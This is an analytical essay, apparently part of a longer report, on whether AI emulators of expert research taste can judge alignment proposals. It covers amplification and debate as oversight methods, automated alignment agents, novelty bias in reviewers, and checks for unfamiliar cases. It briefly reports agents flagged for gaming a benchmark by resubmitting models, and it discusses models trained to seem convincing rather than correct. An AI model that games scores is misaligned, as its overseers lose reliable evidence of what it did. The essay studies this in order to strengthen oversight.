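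Readers argued over this point under an earlier post of his, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One offered a counting argument. Suppose a reviewer would find 2²⁰⁰ texts to be convincing solutions, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. If you train an AI only to be convincing, you have no reason to expect it to produce a correct one. Another reader answered that the same argument would apply to human authors, who sometimes write convincing proposals that are right. A human author can also check how she arrived at her idea, and a reviewer mostly trusts that she isn't searching for whatever will fool him. There is no such assurance about a model that an emulator scores in training.

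Another reader gave the example of cryptography. People needed decades to learn how to recognise a good cipher, by finding all the attacks that matter, and he guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of that effort. On this view, judging work becomes easy only after a field has learned how to judge it, and alignment research hasn't learned that yet.

Some of the disagreement over whether judging a solution is easier than producing one is about what the claim means. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his differences with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to how easy it is to check a solution. He uses the ordinary goods in his house to test whether buyers can judge what they get. One reply was that a refrigerator with hidden flaws would count against the claim only if building a better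 one from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws, since judging can be hard and still be easier than producing.

The reply has a more specific weakness for an emulator of research taste, because the cases where judging is clearly easier are mostly ones that don't need taste. A judge has a lot to work with when checking a finished proof or program, but taste means judging a proposal before anyone has the results. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on such judgements only 53% of the time before discussing their verdicts.

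### Giving the judge more time and help

A developer can take an emulator beyond the verdict its expert would give in ten minutes by running it for longer, giving it search tools, or running many copies that check each other's work. Christiano has proposed several methods like these for *amplifying* a human judge.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, starts with a worker who has 15 minutes per task. In one such task, the worker can solve only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. The paper then considers a sequence of these tasks, in which each worker continues from the previous worker's notes, so 40 tasks give ten hours of work. Ought considers the simplest approaches insufficient for difficult problems, but treats them as parts of better approaches.

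Christiano's idealised version has a person answer a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She can therefore consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. In a practical version, developers would start with a weak AI that learns from a person's judgements. The person then uses several copies of it as assistants, which improves her judgements, and the next version of the AI learns from those. To judge a research proposal, one copy might search for earlier work, another might check whether the measure could improve while what it stands for gets worse, and a third might argue against funding. A fourth would read their reports and decide whether to fund it.

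This should remove errors made in haste, which are common. A second look brought Cooper's ratings closer to her group's final average, and some of the disagreements among the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study came from misreading. But a model won't necessarily benefit, since most of the models Baig and colleagues tested did no better with longer reasoning.

It is less clear that amplification can give the judges an idea none of them has. In an exchange that MIRI published, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of a smart agent that hasn't learned much mathematics, each running for at most one day. He doubted that any arrangement of these copies could reach advanced mathematics, because none of them would have time to learn it. A research judgement that depends on a month spent absorbing a new way of thinking might be out of reach for the same reason.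 Copies of an expert also share her misconceptions, so asking more of them won't reveal a misconception unless one of them checks an outside source, such as data or a published result.

### Breaking a judgement into checkable parts

Researchers on scalable oversight try to improve the judge's signal in a related way, by reducing a question she can't answer to smaller ones she can. In a debate, for example, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers. If the dispute comes down to one step, the judge only has to decide whether that step is correct. Leike expects unaided people to miss some flaws, so he relies on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them.

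Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in these methods. The first is that some of the smaller questions remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one weak model is to a much stronger one. Dividing the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The second is that the methods mostly assume the answers are simple to combine. This is true in a debate about a logical argument, but in a safety assessment the parts are probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers. To give people less to check, Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other things, having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, scored by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them.

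Another option is to train a model on tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design an experiment to find out whether a new model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training is no better than the tests, so if the tests don't measure honesty, the model's predictions won't either. People also can't tell whether the skill carried over if they can't evaluate the experiments the model designs.

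They propose two ways to study the problem where somebody knows the answer. Researchers could use tasks that an expert finds easy to judge and a non-expert finds hard, and see whether oversight methods help the non-expert. They could also use research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the outcome exists but the model hasn't seen it. A judge trained on such outcomes would learn to predict what happened instead of copying an expert. It could therefore correct the expert's biases, but it would depend on new cases resembling the ones it was trained on.

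### Replacing taste with measurement

A team that can score research results can try ideas instead of having to predict which ones are good. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this in August 2026 on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests.

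For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model. An agent read earlier work and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. A separate system ran the tests, so the agents never saw the questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

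closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that left any benchmark no better than before scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

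Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). All ten also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never worked on. The team paid 28 researchers to propose a method each in up to eight hours. The researchers had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

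The comparison favoured the agents, who saw a score after every attempt while the researchers never saw one. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of three points in their scores, the best would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in numbers people can't match, not as a direct comparison.

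In a second experiment, which bears more directly on taste, the team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, one idea each, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's sense of where to start apparently added nothing beyond what the agents could learn from a few dozen scored attempts, although the agents in both groups had read the same published work by people.

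In an early test on a much larger system, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model's alignment score was 65%, close to the 72% of the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Both scores come from the kind of automated audit whose results Sonnet was trying to improve, so they are weak evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

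Despite these scores, parts of the work needed checking. All ten reported methods made the small models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The rule against damage didn't catch this because it could only detect larger drops. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, most often for resubmitting the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

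They limit their claims to failures that somebody can already measure. A new or rare kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues add that if agents also invent the measures, a flaw in one will affect all the research that relies on it. The researcher in the opening case rejected a proposal because it would have measured the wrong thing, and this approach needs the same judgement before it can start. Chen's team found that agents working on a single benchmark produced methods that didn't carry over to others. To choose a varied set of benchmarks, the team read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate by hand.

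## Novel problems, where past verdicts stop being a guide

An AI trained to reproduce an expert's judgement repeats her mistakes on hard problems if it copies her accurately. It can also misjudge problems she would get right, when none of the past verdicts it learned from resemble the new case.

### Meehl's broken leg

In Meehl's 1954 broken-leg example, a sociologist's formula gives Professor X a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor then says that the professor has a broken leg. The sociologist should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs.

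Some critics of formulas went much further. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, each one is still certain either to reoffend or not to, for reasons in his own life. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But uniqueness isn't enough reason to set a formula aside, because the cases it gets right are unique too. Every research proposal is also unique, and what matters is whether it differs from earlier ones in a way that would change the expert's verdict.

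People are poor at spotting these exceptions. According to the notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, statistical formulas often did better than experts even when the experts had seen the formula's answer, apparently because the experts gave their own judgement too much weight. If they had overruled the formula only for real exceptions, they would have beaten it. When the verdict is yes or no, overruling a formula helps only if it is wrong on more than half of the cases the expert picks. Suppose the formula is right on 70 cases out of 100, and the expert overrules it on 20 that she thinks are exceptions. If those 20 are no different from the rest, the formula was right on 14 of them, and her changes reduce the number of correct verdicts from 70 to 62.

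A broken leg is also an unusually clear exception, since anyone can confirm it and its effect on the evening's plans is nearly certain. A feeling that a proposal is "different" is harder for others to confirm, and its bearing on the outcome is less certain.

### New proposals, new facts and changed minds

Suppose an emulator learned from 600 verdicts that an expert gave up to last spring, nearly all on proposals to test AI models by asking them questions. It could now fail for three separate reasons:

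- *A new kind of proposal.* A team wants to study how hundreds of AI agents behave when they share a message board. The expert has never judged anything like it, but after an afternoon's thought she would fund it. The emulator has to rely on the least dissimilar proposals it has seen, or on whatever opinion the underlying model had before fine-tuning.
- *A new fact about the world.* A team wants to extend a popular test for deception. The proposal looks like dozens that she approved, but last week a laboratory showed that models can recognise the test, so she would reject it.
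- *A changed mind.* Neither the proposal nor the evidence is new, but over the summer she has come to think that tests of this kind teach the field very little.

New facts can affect a whole research portfolio. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human experts might be more open to proposals about an emerging challenge, such as a new virus, and that replacing the experts entirely with models could leave research less able to respond. The study didn't measure this, so it is a conjecture.

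Experts can also change their minds quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". An emulator trained on his opinions from September would presumably have dismissed any project that depended on such a result.

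Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. A developer can usually recognise a new kind of proposal from its text. A new fact isn't in the proposal, but a search of recent papers might find it. A change of mind may not show until the expert next judges something, and even then it can look like ordinary inconsistency. A developer can tell the two apart by asking her to rejudge old cases, which would also reveal criteria that drifted while she was grading. Suppose she normally reverses one verdict in five on a second reading, but now reverses seven of ten verdicts on deception tests. Her usual inconsistency would produce seven or more reversals less than one time in 1,000.

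### How reviewers treat novel work

An emulator may also have learned a bias against novelty from the reviewers it copies. The best evidence that reviewers have this bias comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), in which Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university. They assigned proposals to evaluators at random, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because evaluators who choose their own proposals might pick the ones they expect to like.

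Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, a summary of a 2012 version of the study, reports that a proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, and that doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the difference. If a funder supports the top tenth of proposals, this would move a proposal from the 92nd percentile to about the 87th, below the cutoff.

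Evaluators in the 2016 paper were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists reward ideas resembling their own and value an idea's probability of being true over its novelty. Both findings could be true, because a scientist might like ideas similar to her own and still see more faults in work from her own subject.

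Tracking rejected papers shows whether reviewers miss important work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers were cited more on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers. Editors had turned down 12 of these without sending them to reviewers.

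Missing all 14 is less damning than it sounds, because rejected manuscripts made up 92% of the papers that were eventually published. A lottery that accepted 62 of those papers at random would also have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The editors' judgement was useful on average, but there is no sign that it helped them find the very best papers. Some of the 14 may also have suited specialist journals better.

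Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes a study of economics journals in which papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the most cited. Reviews also predicted citations among rejected papers.

### AI reviewers and work that succeeded later

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on machine-learning papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. They fine-tuned a small model on peer reviews from a set of 20,861 papers, which made it imitate the typical reviewer. They then trained a copy of it further, rewarding scores that matched the papers' later citations.

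On the 1,000 most-cited papers in the rejected group, the reviewers' scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with citations, compared with 0.68 for the emulator and 0.78 for the model trained on citations. As with Goldberg's psychologists, a model trained to imitate people's judgements outperformed those people, here even on papers they had rejected.

These figures should be treated with caution. The reviewers' average score was 5.3 for the most-cited tenth of the papers and 5.1 for the least-cited tenth, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.49. The underlying model's original training data may also have included information about some of the papers. Rasool and colleagues report that their final model gave 10.2% of these papers a score of at least 7, compared with 1.8% for the human reviewers. But the test papers were chosen because people had rejected them, and the model scored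 papers about one point higher on average, so more of its scores would reach any fixed threshold.

Models without such training have their own tendencies. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that they mostly gave research ideas a 3 or 4 out of 5 for novelty and seldom called an idea unoriginal. Studies cited in *Justice in Judgment* (2025) suggest that AI reviewers put technical soundness before novelty and may penalise innovative work. In the *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulation, human reviewers saw value in papers that AI reviewers had consistently scored low.

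AI judges can also overrate novelty. When *HindSight* (2026) compared AI judges' scores with what researchers later published, the ideas the judges rated most novel tended to be speculative and have little later impact. The study acknowledges that its measure may undervalue revolutionary ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that AI judges gave high novelty scores to research questions written by models, while human experts preferred the questions from real papers and often called the models' questions narrow. An emulator built on such a model could combine the expert's habits with the model's, and these may conflict.

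### A failure that a benchmark hides

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are unusual. An emulator matches the expert on 75% of the ordinary ones but only 50% of the unusual ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy is

(950 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 73.75%.

If it judged both kinds equally well, it would score 75%. Even with all 1,000 proposals in the test, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a tester probably wouldn't notice the difference.

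The unusual proposals may hold most of the value, though. Suppose the expert would fund a tenth of each kind, 95 ordinary proposals and five unusual ones, and is right about all of them. If a good ordinary project is worth 1 and a good unusual one is worth 40, the total value is 95 + 200 = 295, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the five unusual proposals. The table compares three emulators that all match the expert on 75% of the good ordinary proposals and 75% of the bad ones.

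| How the emulator treats unusual proposals | Accuracy on the 50 unusual ones | Overall accuracy | Share of the value it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges them as well as ordinary ones | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Guesses | 50% | 73.75% | 58% |
| Rejects all of them | 90% | 75.75% | 24% |

The emulator that rejects everything unusual has the highest accuracy but finds the least value. A novelty penalty learned from past reviewers would push an emulator toward rejecting unusual work, and a developer who compared only overall accuracy would choose the emulator that rejects all of it.

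A tester can score unusual proposals separately and count how many of the expert's favourites among them the emulator misses. Fifty unusual cases are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 50% from 75%, but a benchmark drawn at random would need about 1,000 cases to include that many.

The factor of 40 is invented, but some evidence suggests that unusual work does have more extreme results. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used open language models to measure the *perplexity*, or improbability, of the abstracts of more than two million papers published just after the models' training ended. The papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most dismissed work. In the humanities, however, the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

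### Sending unfamiliar cases to the expert

One remedy is for the expert to judge unfamiliar proposals herself. Suppose a detector in the same example flags 80% of the unusual proposals and wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones. She would read 40 + 95 = 135 proposals, which takes about 22 hours at ten minutes each. If she judges them all correctly and the emulator guesses on the ten unusual ones that the detector missed, the funder finds 86% of the value. If she instead read 135 proposals chosen at random, the funder would find 64%.

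*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a scheme already in use at the la Caixa foundation in Spain, in which language models score proposals and two human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and both experts judge it weak. This protects an unusual proposal that the model underrates, if at least one expert sees its merits in a quick reading.

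La Caixa picks proposals by their scores, so it doesn't need a model that can recognise unfamiliar work. For a funder that does, one possible signal is perplexity, which measures how far a text departs from everything a language model has read. In Zhang and Evans's study, different models ranked papers by perplexity in almost the same order, and replacing words with synonyms changed the values only slightly, so perplexity doesn't just reflect unusual wording. But an emulator is weak wherever it lacks verdicts from its expert, and perplexity could miss a topic that is common in the literature but new to her.

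A developer can also ask the model directly whether a question is new. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six leading systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, with the papers that answered them removed from the search results. Asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it.

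On a separate set that mixed studied and unstudied questions, the models were right 89–99% of the time, so they weren't just answering "no" to everything. More capable models tended to judge more accurately, but the gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers was also wider. When Zyskind built each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers, Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. A funder should therefore ask separately whether a proposal is new, instead of looking for hints in the emulator's review. The answer shows whether anyone has studied the question, but that is only a rough guide to whether the emulator can predict the expert's opinion of it.

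Low confidence is another possible signal. The journal-tier models were more often right when they were confident, but only on pitches of the kind they had trained on. According to *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models have limited ability to tell when to defer to someone else unless developers train them to. Xu, Lu and colleagues found in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) that passing a reward model's uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge worked much better than passing on the same number at random, so uncertainty is somewhat informative. But they also note that reward models perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

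None of these signals would catch the proposal to extend the deception test. It resembles proposals the expert used to approve, so the emulator would wrongly approve it with high confidence.

### Collecting new verdicts

The expert also has to judge some ordinary-looking proposals, to catch failures that no detector flags. If a tenth of new proposals involve deception tests, a random sample of 30 a month would include about three of them, enough to notice her change of mind within a month or two. The sample would include only one or two unusual proposals, so she should also read a separate batch of those.

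The developer then has to decide what to do with the expert's old verdicts, which cause the same trouble in training as criteria that drift during grading. If each verdict is dated, the developer can drop the outdated ones. The journal study found a similar effect across a whole field, where a model trained on older articles did clearly worse on recent ones.

An emulator doesn't always need new verdicts from the expert to handle new facts. With a search tool, it could find last week's result about the deception test and take it into account. But it would still have to guess how much that result matters to this expert, who might think the test is worth repairing.

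### Using several emulators

A funder could also run several emulators and send the expert any proposal on which they disagree. This works only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n judges have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

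n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Three judges with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, whereas three with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Emulators trained on the same expert from the same base model would probably be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to share their mistakes.

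AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper (60.0% against 48.2%), but pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

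Disagreement between emulators is a good reason to consult the expert, but agreement is only weak evidence that the expert isn't needed. Emulators of different experts might disagree in more informative ways, because their training data would differ. But on a proposal unlike anything those experts had judged, the emulators could all reproduce the judgement of the underlying model they share.

### Asking for reasons

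An emulator's reasons can show that it is relying on something that doesn't apply. If it rejects the message-board study because "the sample of questions is too small", the expert can see that it has mistaken the study for a questionnaire.

Good reasons don't guarantee a good verdict, though. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models' explanations of an idea's novelty often resembled human reasoning, while their final grades were biased towards the middle of the scale. The reasons may also be factually wrong. In Zyskind's study, 34 of the models' 43 claims that a paper nearly answered one of the 40 new questions were wrong. When he had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

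It is probably more useful to ask the emulator for reasons that someone can check quickly. It could name the past proposal most similar to the new one, give the expert's verdict on it, and list the differences between the two. The expert could then tell in a minute or so whether the comparison holds, without reading the whole proposal.

### Novel problems that come with a check

AI systems can deal with novel problems. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of results by AI systems and people working with them. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann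 Hypothesis*.

Some of these results used ideas far from the problems where they originated. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick from his own work in OpenAI's October solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". This makes it hard to argue that such systems can only repeat patterns from familiar cases.

Mathematics also has a way to tell successes from failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, of which 42% came with a complete machine-checked proof. The model failed on more than nine problems in ten, but this did little harm because people could discard the failures. Checking also caught errors after the release, when three of the published proofs were withdrawn and 14 needed repairs.

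Suppose an emulator gave verdicts on 4,000 unusual proposals and showed real insight on one in ten. Nobody could pick out those 400, because nobody can check a verdict until someone has carried out the project. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky said that the methods behind it should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", but choosing between proposals isn't in that category.

An emulator's main obstacle on novel proposals is therefore probably a lack of evidence about what this expert would think and, later, about whether she was right. Lack of ability is probably a smaller obstacle, and it will matter less as models improve. A very capable model might judge a new kind of proposal better than she does, but it might be years before anyone could tell its insight from a mistake. Until then, her considered verdict is the best check available, so her reading time is best spent on the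 proposals least like those she has judged before.
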